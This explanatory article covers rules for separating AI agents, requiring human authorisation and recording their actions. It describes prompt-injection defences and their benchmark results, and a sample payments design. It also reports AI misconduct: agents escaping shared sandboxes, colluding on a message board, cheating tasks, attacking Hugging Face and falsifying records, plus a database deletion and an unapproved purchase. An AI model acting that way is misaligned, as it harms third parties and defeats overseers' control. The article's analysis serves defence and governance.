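# Separation, human authorisation and transparency rules for AI systems

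## The three rules and the failures they are meant to prevent

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over several steps, using tools to do things such as run code, send messages or move money. People who want to limit the damage agents can do have proposed three kinds of rule. The first keeps AI systems apart, the second requires a human to authorise certain actions before an agent takes them, and the third requires organisations to disclose how their systems work and what those systems have done.

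All three rules regulate the powers a system has, so they are stricter for a mediocre agent with access to a bank account than for a highly capable system that can only answer questions. The main alternative is to regulate capability. Two members of the US Congress introduced a bill in September 2026 that would do this by banning AI systems that surpass humans.

### How a model's output becomes an action

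Most current agents are built around a language model, which produces only text. For that text to have effects, the deployer (the organisation that puts the AI system to use, whether or not it also developed it) connects the model to tools. The model then writes a tool call, a short request in a fixed format that names a tool and fills in the details. Ordinary software reads the request and runs it, presenting a credential, such as a password or digital key, to another system, which accepts it as proof of access rights and makes the change.

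A hypothetical company uses three AI agents to pay its suppliers. The first reads invoices and extracts the supplier's name, the amount and the bank account. The second prepares a payment from those details. The third releases the payments, 10,000 of them a day. When the third agent's model writes a request to pay £4,200 into a given account, the software around it sends the request to the bank with the company's credential, and the bank moves the money. Without the credential, the model could still write the same request, but it would have no effect.

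*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes what an agent can do from what it has the right to do. K is the set of actions the agent can technically produce, given its model, tools, credentials and surroundings. A is its effective authority, the actions open to it under current conditions and within the limits that its principal (the person or organisation it acts for) has declared. For example, if a research agent can write a valid order to a stockbroker but has no authority to place it, the order is in K but not in A.

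This creates two risks. The releasing agent might pay a stranger, which lies inside K but outside A, or it might pay a genuine supplier ten times what the company owes, which lies inside both. Limits on access can stop the payment to the stranger but not the overpayment, because paying suppliers is the agent's job. Only a check on that particular payment would catch the overpayment.

Computers have enforced limits of this sort for decades. An operating system, for example, controls which files a program may open. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) extends the comparison to agents, with fixed rules determining what an agent is permitted to do and the model, whose output is probabilistic, determining what it is able to do. The comparison is imperfect. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) points out that an agent can find and interact with other agents while running, so its boundaries change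 in a way that those of older software do not. Even a small job, such as writing tests for a new software feature, involves several systems, each with its own permissions (technical grants that let a system perform a type of action or reach a resource). Organisations' existing access controls were also designed when users were people, and *AI Security Priorities* (2026) warns that they do not fully account for the speed and scale at which agents work.

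### What each rule is for

Under the separation rule, an AI system may share with other AI systems only what an enforced boundary, called a partition, lets through. A partition can cover data, messages, credentials or machines. The rule is meant to prevent harm that spreads from one system to another, or that several systems produce by working together.

Errors can spread quietly through a chain of agents. Artzt and deVadoss observe in *Agentic AI Is acting, but the law still assumes humans* that a later agent may take an earlier one's error for fact and turn it into an irreversible action before anyone has looked at the whole chain. Suppose the invoice-reading agent gets one digit of an account number wrong. The preparing agent has no other source for the number and copies it, and the releasing agent pays. A partition would not prevent this, because the first agent has to pass on the account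 number. It would help if a fraudulent invoice made the first agent misbehave, because that agent would have no bank credential on its side of the boundary and could not move money itself.

The separation rule concerns AI systems and their powers. Competition lawyers use the term "structural separation" differently, to mean breaking up companies that own several stages of a supply chain. In AI, this might mean barring cloud companies from the market for AI models, according to the AI Now Institute's *Promote a Sharp-Edged Competition Toolkit to De-Rig the AI Market*.

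Under the authorisation rule, an agent must not carry out a consequential action until a person approves it. An action is consequential if its effects are large, hard to reverse, or fall on people's rights or safety. A mechanism outside the AI system, called an authorisation gate, holds the action until the required person, called the approver, consents. The rule is meant to prevent irreversible mistakes and misuse by someone who uses the agent for a purpose its owner would reject.

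*The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), a report from Apollo Research, describes two such mistakes. A coding system wiped an entire production database despite an explicit instruction to change nothing. OpenAI's agent Operator made a purchase when its user had asked only for the cheapest option, although OpenAI had trained it to seek consent before buying things. In both cases, the only limit the report mentions is an instruction to the model or a habit from its training. A gate outside the model would have made the purchase wait, whatever the model produced. The report classes both events as minor and easy to contain, so they are evidence that this kind of failure happens, but only weak evidence of how bad it could get.

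Prior approval is one part of human oversight, which includes all the ways people monitor, interrupt or override an AI system. Artzt and deVadoss's test for all such oversight is whether the responsible person has the information, authority and time to stop an action before the harm occurs. A right to intervene fails this test if nobody could use it in practice.

The transparency rule requires organisations to disclose that they use an AI system, how it works, or what it did. The audience may be the public, the people whom a decision affects, auditors or regulators. The rule is meant to prevent harm that nobody can see or trace. If a supplier complains that three months of invoices have gone unpaid, a company with an audit log, a tamper-resistant record of what each agent did, when and under whose authority, can find the payments and the step at which the account number changed. Without the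 log, it can only guess which of its three agents went wrong. Tracing may be hard even with good records because, according to Artzt and deVadoss, harm rarely comes from a single defective step and tends to come from a mixture of poor data, too much authority, ambiguous instructions and weak rules about when to call in a human.

Disclosure by itself stops no payment. It works through whoever reads the record and has the power to do something about it.

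### Limiting powers or limiting capability

Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar of Texas want to limit how capable AI can become. They announced their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in early September 2026 and introduced it later that month as S. 5493 in the Senate and H.R. 10538 in the House. The bill would permanently ban AI that surpasses human cognitive abilities across most fields, or that can take actions that could destroy or disempower humanity. People who recklessly violate certain provisions could go to prison for up to 20 years.

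The bill would also pause the development of "advanced" AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was staffed and had safety rules in place. Under the House version, a system generally counts as advanced if training it took at least 10²⁵ computing operations, a figure the department's secretary would adjust every year, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. During the pause, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune such a system. Afterwards, developers would have to submit plans before starting work and obtain final approval before releasing a system to the public, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

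Gleb Tsipursky, a consultant who helps organisations adopt AI, responded to the announcement with an opinion piece in the progressive outlet Common Dreams before the text of the bill was out. He thinks Sanders and Casar are right about the danger, but wants Congress to add something more immediate. He starts from the July 2026 breach of the AI platform Hugging Face by hundreds of OpenAI agents acting together without human approval. He argues that people can ask whether a model should have credentials, run code, reach a network or spend money without first settling whether it is "superintelligent". "Authority is easier to observe," he writes, because a system either can or cannot reach a protected database. In his view, rules that depend on benchmark scores or a human-level performance threshold would leave developers debating definitions for years while deployment went ahead.

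He would therefore scale the safeguards to each system's authority. A program that summarises memos would have light requirements. An agent that can log in to live systems, change infrastructure or make purchases would be subject to all three rules. It would need an isolated environment, limited credentials, human approval for high-impact actions, strict logging, limits on how fast it can act, and a reliable means of shutting it down.

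The bill's history gives some support to his worry about definitions. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the summary that Sanders and Casar released with their announcement, covered systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, or that could easily be modified to do so. By the day of introduction, the definition required an AI that "exceeds" human performance across most domains, as quoted in Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. The later wording no longer covers a system that only equals people at many tasks. The ban's reach had therefore changed considerably within weeks, before any court or regulator had tried to apply it.

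Still, the objection applies to only part of the bill. The pause depends on a count of computing operations, which is a crude measure of capability, but developers can calculate it before training begins.

Stix and colleagues reach a position close to Tsipursky's but argue for it more carefully. They study loss of control, situations where people can no longer reliably direct or stop an AI system, and find three gaps in the case for capability thresholds. Researchers do not agree on which capabilities would make such a loss possible. Where they agree on a capability, they disagree about its components, such as whether a system would have to be able to copy itself. Nobody has established the level at which any given capability becomes dangerous. Anthropic's threshold for AI research, for example, was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company,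 while Google DeepMind's was a substantial acceleration of AI progress. Thresholds for single capabilities also do not usually account for the possibility that capabilities may combine.

Stix and colleagues propose to work on three outside factors in the meantime: deployment context, affordances and permissions. The deployment context is what a system is used for and in what setting. A system that transcribes archive documents for an army carries a different risk from one that helps the army select targets. Affordances are the means a system has to affect the world, such as internet access or an email account. Permissions determine which of those means it may use, so a system with access to a social media site might be allowed to read posts but not publish them. For both affordances and permissions, they recommend least privilege, which means giving a system only what its task needs.

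Tsipursky is right that authority is easier to observe when the question is about a single grant. Both the invented company and an inspector can look up whether its invoice-reading agent holds a bank credential. But permissions differ enormously in how much they allow. Permission to release payments allows one type of action, while permission to run arbitrary code on a machine, which is also a single entry in a list, allows more actions than anyone could write down. As Stix and colleagues note, a system with that permission can use it without the user's knowledge. A regulator could quickly confirm that a system has the permission and still be unsure what the system could do with it.

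A deeper objection, which Stix and colleagues raise against their own framework, is that limiting a system's permissions achieves little once it can acquire more by itself. A more advanced system might persuade or pressure people into granting it further access, or get round the limits in unforeseen ways. Some permissions make this easier. For example, a system that manages credentials may be able to raise its own privileges. People also have an incentive to loosen the limits, because a tightly limited agent is less useful. Stix and colleagues expect society eventually to reach what they call a "state of vulnerability", in which a sufficiently capable system has, or could obtain by itself, enough access to cause a loss of control as soon as something goes wrong. In the notation above, A would then no longer constrain the system, and only K would matter.

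The Hugging Face breach is an awkward example for Tsipursky on this point. The attack was already outside the agents' scope, so a rule denying them the authority to attack would have changed nothing unless some mechanism had enforced it. Whether a mechanism can restrain a system depends on the system's capabilities. The payments company cannot be sure that its agents are unable to widen their own permissions unless somebody has tested the model for that ability. Rules about authority therefore postpone the argument over capability but do not settle it. Stix and colleagues claim no more than this, and offer their framework as a complement for now and the near future.

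A ban on superintelligence would not cover less capable systems that can still do damage. The system that deleted the database was not superintelligent, and the three payment agents could lose a great deal of money without coming near the bill's definition. Limits on powers are more relevant to the agents companies already use. The case for restricting what developers build is much stronger when a system could defeat those limits, and it does not depend on anyone having set the permissions correctly.

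### Laws, bills, guidance and proposals

The three rules appear in texts of very different legal force. Binding law creates duties that an authority can enforce. The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, requires the developer of a high-risk system (the "provider" in the Act) to document the system, provide for human oversight and monitor its performance once it is on the market. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) explains that a statute can create a duty but leave its operation to later rules. The EU has already revised the schedule for several of the high-risk duties through Regulation 2026/1744.

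The Sanders–Casar bill binds nobody until a legislature passes it. The same is true of the July 2026 bills on shutdown capability and testing before deployment that *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes.

Guidance is advice from a public body or an industry group, such as the AI Risk Management Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Prabhakar and colleagues note that guidance can explain a practice in more detail than a statute does, but that an organisation may face no penalty for ignoring it. The accord on AI that the heads of several leading companies signed with President Trump in September 2026 is voluntary too.

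Academic proposals are often the most detailed but have the least force, because nobody has to follow them. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026), for instance, proposes giving agents standing permissions for routine tasks that are easy to reverse, and varying permissions with the risk in fields such as healthcare. Even a coherent proposal may not have been tried by any company.

The United States has no comprehensive federal AI statute, although states have made binding rules for particular uses. The Standard reports that Executive Order 14409 rules out mandatory licensing before developers release new models. Bills that the outgoing Congress has not passed will lapse in January 2027, when Democrats take control, so Sanders and Casar would have to reintroduce theirs. Several other drafts are circulating, some of them bipartisan. According to the Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set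 their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026), lawmakers in early December 2026 had no clear consensus on which core ideas a final law might contain or whether it should override existing state rules.

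## How a partition between AI systems is built

Something other than the model has to enforce a partition. Even if the payments company tells its invoice-reading agent to ignore any orders inside an invoice, models sometimes obey such orders anyway, and the instruction can't block the tool call that follows.

*NOMOS* (2026) compares several defences on simulated tasks that contain prompt injections, instructions that an attacker plants in text the agent will read. Without a defence, the attacks succeeded 46.5% of the time. Marking outside text as data lowered this to 36.5%, and repeating the user's request lowered it to 31.9%. Both are only prompts for the model to be more careful. Removing tools that a task did not appear to need cut the rate to 11.8%, and an automated check on every tool call cut it to zero.

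### What a partition can separate

An operator can separate AI systems at the network by running each on its own machine and controlling the connections between them. Hempel, Loose and colleagues (2026), in *Kairos*, built such a boundary for coding agents. The agent runs inside a virtual machine, a software imitation of a separate computer. It can affect the outside only by changing files in a working folder, making network requests or replying to its user. Software outside the machine inspects each file change and request before letting it through, which adds about two milliseconds to a file operation and about one to a request. This includes changes and requests made by scripts the agent writes and runs, which a checker at the tool interface would miss. The agent's text still goes to the company that supplies its model, and its replies go to the user. Hempel and colleagues assume the supplier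 does not collude with an attacker and leave harmful replies out of scope.

With separate credentials, each agent presents its own key, and the system that receives the key, such as the bank's, enforces the boundary. In *AgentCap* (2026), software between the agent and its tools similarly forwards a call only after checking that the agent has permission to make it. Any action within an agent's permissions still goes through, so an agent allowed to email customers can send them emails that are wrong or make no sense.

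Files and databases have their own access controls, but a language model's working memory has none. The model reads everything in that memory as one run of text, so a confidential document can influence whatever it writes next. Designers address this by giving separate jobs separate memories. In *AgentSys* (2026), the main agent's memory leaves out the reasoning used in each subtask. The agent completed slightly more ordinary tasks than one without the partition, apparently because its memory held less irrelevant text. The subtasks' results still cross the partition, as would any notes that agents save in a shared folder.

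Routing software can also restrict which agents may send messages to which others, and in what form. For instance, it can accept a supplier number, an amount and an account number but no free text. A fixed form makes it hard for an injected instruction to pass from one agent to the next, but it doesn't prevent an agent from sending a false account number.

Separating models and suppliers depends more on purchasing than on software. A company might use one supplier's product to read invoices and another's to check payments, with contracts that require both suppliers to disclose their underlying models. Without that requirement, it could unknowingly buy two products that run on the same model, though even different models can share weaknesses.

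Finally, an operator can divide duties so that no agent performs every step of a job. Workflow software enforces the division, for example by rejecting a request to release a payment if it comes from the agent that prepared the payment. The work still has to pass between the agents, and the second may accept the first one's mistakes.

### Access rules from before AI agents

Most of the rules behind these boundaries are decades old. Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* set out eight design principles in 1975. One was least privilege, which Stix and colleagues now recommend for AI systems. For example, the agent that prepares payments needs to add entries to the payment queue but not delete them, so it gets permission only to add.

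How well this works depends on how finely the system can divide permissions. The tool filter in *NOMOS* decided once per task which tools the agent could have and removed some that it needed, so the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed fell by 20.8 percentage points. The check on each call lowered that share by 8.3 points, but each defence had only 48 ordinary runs, so this is a difference of four runs. Permissions can also be limited in time. Cryptosmith's *Security Design Principles* gives the example of the Unix command sudo, which lets a user hold an administrator's rights temporarily for one task. An agent could likewise receive a bank key for one payment and lose it afterwards.

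Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of separation of privilege holds that a lock that needs two keys is safer than a lock that needs one. Suppose the bank accepts payments above £10,000 only with two digital signatures, one from the releasing agent and one from the finance director. An attacker who controls the agent still cannot make a large payment. The benefit disappears if the company stores both signing keys on the same server.

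Separation of duties divides the steps of a transaction among different people. David Clark and David Wilson made it central to their 1987 model of commercial security. If one clerk orders goods, another confirms the delivery and a third approves the payment, no single clerk can invent a supplier and pay it. Unlike a two-key rule, which protects a single action, separation of duties makes several people check different facts about the same transaction. For AI agents, the rule raises the new question of whether two copies of one model count as two parties. A workflow program that checks only account names would accept them as two.

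David Brewer and Michael Nash published the fourth rule, known as the Chinese Wall policy, in 1989 for firms that advise competing clients. Unlike an ordinary list of permissions, it depends on what the user has already read. Sandhu's *The Chinese Wall Lattice* gives the example of two banks, A and B, and two oil companies, X and Y. The banks form one conflict-of-interest class and the oil companies another, and a consultant may read about at most one company in each class. The consultant can start with any of the four files. After opening Bank A's file, the consultant can no longer open Bank B's but can still choose either X's or Y's.

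In symbols, a subject may read an object *o* if, for every object *o′* it has already read,

company(*o*) = company(*o′*) or class(*o*) ≠ class(*o′*).

A rule that limits only what agents can read still lets information pass indirectly between competitors. Suppose one agent works for Bank A and Oil Company X, and another works for Bank B and Oil Company X. If the first agent copies Bank A's lending plans into X's file, the second can read them there and use them for Bank B. Brewer and Nash therefore added a write rule. As given in the University of Texas at Austin's *The Chinese Wall Policy*, the rule lets a subject (here, an agent) write to a company's file only if it can't read any other company's unsanitised data, meaning data not disguised to hide which company it concerns. An agent that can read such data from both Bank A and X therefore can't write to either company's file.

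Capozucca, Cristiá and colleagues (2024) point out that a subject can lose write access over time, and that the original model's specification of write access allows several interpretations. In the lecture's wording, "can read" might cover only the files that an agent has opened or every file it would still be allowed to open. Under the narrower interpretation, an agent that starts with Bank A can write to A's file until it opens X's. An agent that serves many clients would eventually be able to read many files but not write to any of them, so it is simpler to give each client its own agent.

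The rule also assumes that a subject's history stays with it. This holds for a human consultant who has worked for Bank A, but an operator can wipe an AI agent's memory before assigning it to Bank B. Wiping the memory would serve the rule's purpose if A's data were held nowhere else. If the operator had also trained the model on that data, every new copy of the model would retain some of it.

### Separating the model that reads from the model that acts

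Prompt injection is most dangerous when the same model reads untrusted text and chooses the next action. In 2023 the programmer Simon Willison proposed splitting these jobs. A privileged model plans and calls tools but never receives untrusted text. That text goes to a quarantined model, which has no tools and can only return a value such as a name or a date. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) treats this split as a form of separation of duties.

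CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in 2025, builds on Willison's idea by tracking where each value came from. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, work through an example in which a user wants to tell Bob about a meeting and Bob's address is somewhere in a chat channel. It goes like this:

1. The privileged model writes a short program from the user's request alone. The program reads the channel, gets Bob's address from the messages and sends him the note.
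2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It fetches the messages and passes them to the quarantined model, which returns an address.
3. The interpreter stores the address with a tag that records where it came from and who may read it.
4. Before sending the note, the interpreter runs a policy, a piece of code that looks at the tool, the values and their tags, and allows or denies the call.

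An attacker who posts in the channel cannot add a step to the program, because the privileged model finished writing it before anything opened the channel. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) reaches the same conclusion for designs of this type. An injection cannot add a tool call, but it can make an answer wrong, and the plan then uses that answer. In the example, the quarantined model might return the attacker's address as Bob's.

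The tags are meant to catch this kind of attack. Under one of Nikolaou and colleagues' sample policies, an agent may never send a direct message to a recipient whose address came from an untrusted source. This stops the attacker, but it also blocks the message the user asked for. Garby and colleagues also found gaps in CaMeL's tracking through which secret information could leak.

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) describes six other designs, which separate reading from acting with varying strictness. In the action-selector pattern, the model turns a request into one of several predefined tool calls and never sees the result. The result therefore cannot mislead the model, but the agent also cannot look something up and act on what it finds.

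### What the separation costs in completed tasks

Researchers usually measure these defences on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks in simulated banking, travel, messaging and office software. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) gives the completion rate in the original CaMeL paper as 67%. Later tests by other groups found lower rates.

With GPT-4.1 as the agent, Hempel and colleagues found that CaMeL cut the attack success rate from 47.0% to 0.2%, but task completion also fell, from 82.7% to 38.0%. With a smaller open model, Qwen3.6-35B, completion fell from 87.0% to 40.4%. With Llama 3.3 70B it fell by only about three percentage points, but that model completed fewer than a third of the tasks even without a defence. In *SecureClaw* (2026), CaMeL stopped all 629 attacks and completed 29 of the 97 tasks. *AgentSys* also reports a completion rate of about 30%, using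 GPT-4o-mini.

Nikolaou and colleagues got a better result with Claude Haiku 4.5, completing 49 of 97 tasks. In 22 of the 48 failed tasks, the plan passed the checks of both CaMeL and their extension of it but did not do what the user wanted. Stronger planning models would probably fix many of these failures, and all the models in these tests are well behind the best available in late 2026. In another 17 tasks, both systems blocked the plan. A better planner might sometimes find a permitted route, but it cannot help when the only source of a necessary value is untrusted. Garby and colleagues report that switching on CaMeL's policy checks halved the number of banking tasks it completed.

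Hempel and colleagues ran every defence without human intervention, so a blocked action stayed blocked. A real deployment could ask the user to confirm that the address is Bob's. Many of the lost tasks would then succeed, but the user would have to answer more questions. CaMeL also costs more to run, with roughly 2.8 times the input text and 2.7 times the output text of a single-model agent. Hempel and colleagues take these figures from the original paper.

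CaMeL's bigger limitation is that it needs a complete plan at the start. *AgentDyn* (2026) tests agents on open-ended tasks, where the right next step depends on what the agent finds along the way. CaMeL completed none of them with any of the four models tried. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapts the design to agents that operate a computer through its screen, a setting that looks even less suitable. The privileged model writes a plan with branches and loops before it has any information from the screen. A quarantined model then looks at screenshots and answers the questions in the plan, and a separate check aborts the run if it detects an attack. The agent can respond to what is on the screen only if the plan already includes a branch for it.

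Kairos, the virtual-machine system by Hempel and colleagues described above, can hold an action as well as release or refuse it. Fixed rules release actions whose values come from trusted sources and refuse forbidden ones. Kairos holds all other actions. Where possible, the agent continues with a temporary copy of its files or a stand-in reply to its request while Kairos gathers evidence about what the action leads to. A second model or a person then decides whether to release it. On AgentDojo, this reduced successful attacks to 2.7% while task completion stayed at 85.1%. When Kairos instead refused every doubtful action, completion halved to 42.7% and security barely changed.

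So a partition need not halve an agent's usefulness, but the gain depends on decisions made by a model that itself reads untrusted text. Hempel and colleagues guarantee that nothing leaves the virtual machine without a decision, but not that the decision is right. When an attacker kept rewriting the injections to get past the defence, 8.8% succeeded. Because AgentDojo has no real machine boundary, the attack tests used an adapter that fed simulated tool calls to the decision system. The results are therefore better evidence for the decision rules than for the virtual machine.

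### One-way data flows in industrial plants

Power stations and waterworks have long separated the computers that run physical equipment from those in the office. In December 2025, nine government agencies from seven countries, including the US cybersecurity agency CISA, published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, which advises on keeping that separation when AI is introduced. It uses a standard scheme of levels. Level 0 contains sensors and other field devices, level 1 the controllers, levels 2 and 3 the systems that supervise a process or a site, and levels 4 and 5 the business networks. Predictive models typically work at levels 0 to 3. Language models typically belong at levels 4 and 5, where they may use data exported from the plant.

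The agencies prefer designs in which the plant pushes data out to the AI system, rather than giving the system a standing connection to fetch it. Where data has to reach a business network, they recommend one-way transfer through an audited holding area. An attacker who took over the AI system would then have no permanent path back to the machinery.

The agencies' example of a suitable use is a system that predicts generator failures 30 days ahead. The plant sends out sensor readings and maintenance records, and the model recommends when to service the generator. Engineers can feed the recommendation into their existing process for approving changes, so a person carries the advice across the boundary. The main risk the agencies list is that a bad prediction might lead the company to replace a part too early, but the model cannot switch off the generator.

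The separation weakens when AI has to act inside the plant. The agencies advise operators to limit active control by AI without a human in the loop, and say that language models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions. They also warn that some equipment now has built-in AI that may need an internet connection, so an operator who buys a new controller could accidentally open a route around the one-way transfer. The agencies therefore want buyers to ask whether the product can run on site, insist on being told what AI it contains, and keep the ability to turn AI features off.

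All of this is voluntary, but it has a practical advantage over many proposals for AI agents because plants already have segmented networks and staff who maintain them.

### Sandbox economies

*Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) applies the idea of a partition to whole markets. It defines a sandbox economy as a set of linked digital markets in which AI agents trade with one another. Such an economy may arise by design or by accident. Its permeability is the extent to which events inside it can affect the outside economy, and the reverse. Tomašev and colleagues expect that, without deliberate action, a large and highly permeable agent economy will emerge by accident. In effect, agents would be taking part in the ordinary economy.

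The main worry is contagion, in which a failure among AI agents spreads to the human economy. Automated trading appears to have set off the "flash crash" of 2010, a sudden market collapse, and those programs were far simpler than current agents. One way to make the partition less permeable would be to give agents their own currency and regulate its exchange for ordinary money. If prices among the agents collapsed, regulators could then try to contain the damage at the exchange.

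The separation is meant to be partial. An agent that books holidays eventually has to deal with real hotels, and Tomašev and colleagues say that a fully impermeable sandbox would be useless. They also describe permeability as a collective property that no single actor controls. A company can seal off its own agents, but it cannot stop competitors from connecting theirs to the open market, and sealed agents may well earn less. Unlike a factory network, an agent economy would therefore need some coordination between firms or governments.

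*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) describes the boundary in more practical terms. Agents would reach outside data through vetted gateways instead of browsing the web, and a human would verify outputs such as code and financial transactions before they took effect in the real world. This is hard to reconcile with the earlier paper, which observes that real-time human oversight will often be impossible because agents can make thousands of decisions in an instant. If most trading stayed inside the sandbox, people could perhaps check the few transactions that leave it. But a sandbox with so little outside trade would be worth less to the people who use it, and there is not yet a market that shows where a workable balance lies.

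### Competitors and shared pricing software

United States law already includes one partition around algorithms, which concerns competitors that use the same pricing software. If rival landlords all feed confidential rents and vacancy figures into one program and follow its recommendations, they can end up coordinating prices without speaking to one another.

The Department of Justice sued RealPage, a company that sells rent-setting software, on this theory in 2024 and proposed a settlement in November 2025. Under the settlement, the software may not use competitors' confidential data to calculate a landlord's rents. RealPage may train its models on such data only when the data is at least 12 months old, and the models may not determine geographic effects for any area smaller than a state. The company must also remove or redesign features that limited price cuts or aligned competing users'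 prices, and accept a court-appointed monitor.

The first of these terms resembles the Brewer–Nash read rule, with landlords in place of banks. The age limit works like sanitising, since last year's rents reveal less about what a competitor is about to do. The monitor matters because the boundary is inside one company's software, where neither tenants nor landlords could see a breach.

New York and California both adopted laws on pricing algorithms in October 2025. New York's law covers residential rents. It targets software that collects prices, supply levels or lease terms from two or more landlords, processes them and recommends what to charge. Landlords can be held liable as well as the software company. California's law covers all industries and defines a common pricing algorithm as a method that two or more people use and that draws on competitor data to influence prices. The law allows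 a company to use or distribute one unless it does so as part of an agreement that restrains trade, or coerces someone into adopting the recommended price.

These rules limit the information that passes between competitors through a shared program. They do much less about competitors with separate programs that can each track the other's advertised prices and respond.

### Partitioning the payments company

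The payments company can now divide up its three agents. Under a sample policy from Nikolaou and colleagues, an agent may not send money if either the recipient or the amount comes from an untrusted source. In the original set-up, this policy would block all 10,000 payments a day, because the company takes both the account number and the amount from the invoice.

The company therefore needs other sources. Suppose it has a register of suppliers and their bank accounts, which only its finance staff can change, and a purchase order for most of what it buys. It can take the account number from the register and the amount from the order. It then needs the invoice only to identify the order and confirm the figures. A small piece of ordinary software compares the figures.

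| Component | May read | May write | May send | Credentials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invoice-reading agent | One invoice at a time | Nothing that outlasts the invoice | Order number, amount and account number, in fixed fields, to the preparing agent | None |
| Preparing agent | Those fields, the supplier register and open orders | Draft payments | Drafts to the checking software | Read-only key to the register and orders |
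| Checking software | Drafts, the register and open orders | The status of each order | Matching drafts to the releasing agent, all others to finance staff | Key to update an order's status |
| Releasing agent | Matching drafts | Payment confirmations | Payment requests to the bank | Bank key that works only for registered accounts |
| Finance staff | Everything, including invoices and the audit log | The supplier register | Decisions on drafts that did not match | Personal logins |

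Every component adds to the audit log automatically, and none can edit it.

If the invoice-reading agent now gets a digit of the account number wrong, the number won't match the register and the payment will be held. If a fraudulent invoice takes control of that agent, the attacker can fill in only three fields. The agent could still make the company pay a genuine bill too early by naming another open order and copying its details correctly. It could not send money to a stranger, because strangers have no registered account. An invoice for ten times the agreed price would fail the comparison with the order.

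The fraudster's best remaining target is the register. If a convincing letter persuaded the finance staff to change a supplier's bank details there, every component would work correctly and the payment would still go to the wrong account. With the partition, preventing this fraud depends on checking a few register changes rather than 10,000 invoices a day, and people can check each change by telephoning the supplier.

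Bills with no fixed price to compare, such as those for electricity or legal advice, go to a person. If one invoice in 50 failed to match, for this or any other reason, staff would have 200 to examine each day, which would take nearly seven hours at two minutes each.

The releasing agent receives drafts that have passed every check and forwards them to the bank, which requires no judgement. CISA's guidance advises operators to consider whether an established technology would meet their needs before they choose AI, and a few lines of ordinary code would be enough for this step.

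## Whether separated systems stay separate and fail independently

The payments company's new design assumes that its agents can communicate only through the routes in the table and that its checks will catch most of an agent's mistakes. Either assumption can fail even if the permissions stay as the company set them.

### The Hugging Face incident

In early July 2026, OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of how well models can break into software. Each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer, and should have had no internet access and no contact with the others. The agents got past these limits through flaws in a service that their sandboxes shared, and set up a message board. Hundreds then used it to organise an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

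OpenAI let three outside researchers study what the agents had done. Two came from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, estimate that about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July, and that about 700 joined the attack. Of the 533 agents active on the board once the attack accelerated, more than 90% quickly took part. About 95% of the agents involved were copies of one internal research model. The rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already publicly available.

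Many of the agents had tasks they could not solve. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the test had 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that came up on the message board were among those 198. The agents worked out how to produce the right answers by cheating, but expected an automated grader to read their records and disqualify them. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to find clues about how this grader worked. OpenAI's version of the grader did not check the records for cheating, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

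The agents' written reasoning shows that they recognised the attack as outside their task. A few withdrew for that reason. One stopped because it had no authority to interfere with a real company's systems, then carried on when another agent posted "GO", which it treated as authorisation.

The agents ran their own code on dozens of Hugging Face servers, obtained a limited amount of private data and acquired credentials for the company's messaging platform. Hugging Face locked them out on 13 July. By 19 July, agents had also gained full administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. OpenAI reports no effect on its products or its customers' data.

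OpenAI had several chances to stop this earlier. Agents had been leaving one another messages since 12 May, and an internal team noticed the messages and some forbidden internet access later that month. On 4 July the agents' traffic crashed the shared service. Security staff closed the flaws they knew about and rebuilt the service, which happened to erase the message board. The response's leaders did not know what the internal team had seen in May, so they treated the problem as an ordinary security fault and let the tests resume. The agents had a new board by 8 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as warnings that OpenAI missed and failed to act on.

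OpenAI had built this partition outside the model, not just in a prompt, and had tested it. But the thousands of identical sandboxes all depended on the same service, so together they were no better than a single sandbox at containing a determined agent. A flaw in that service affected every sandbox, and the first agents to get out told the others how to do it.

The payments company should therefore look for anything that several of its agents can both write to and read. For example, if the agents could read the audit log as well as add to it, they could use it to exchange messages.

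Records can also be less reliable than they look. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified some of the output in at least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts. All the cases they found were small tests and easy to spot, but they could not rule out subtler ones.

OpenAI paused some of its training and is building more isolated sandboxes. It has also added network controls designed so that one compromised component cannot open a route to the internet by itself. For any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, software must now check the model's reasoning for signs of misbehaviour during all training and testing with tools. Serious alerts go to staff, who must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI is also training its models to distrust instructions from agents that have no authority over them, and to stop when a task is impossible.

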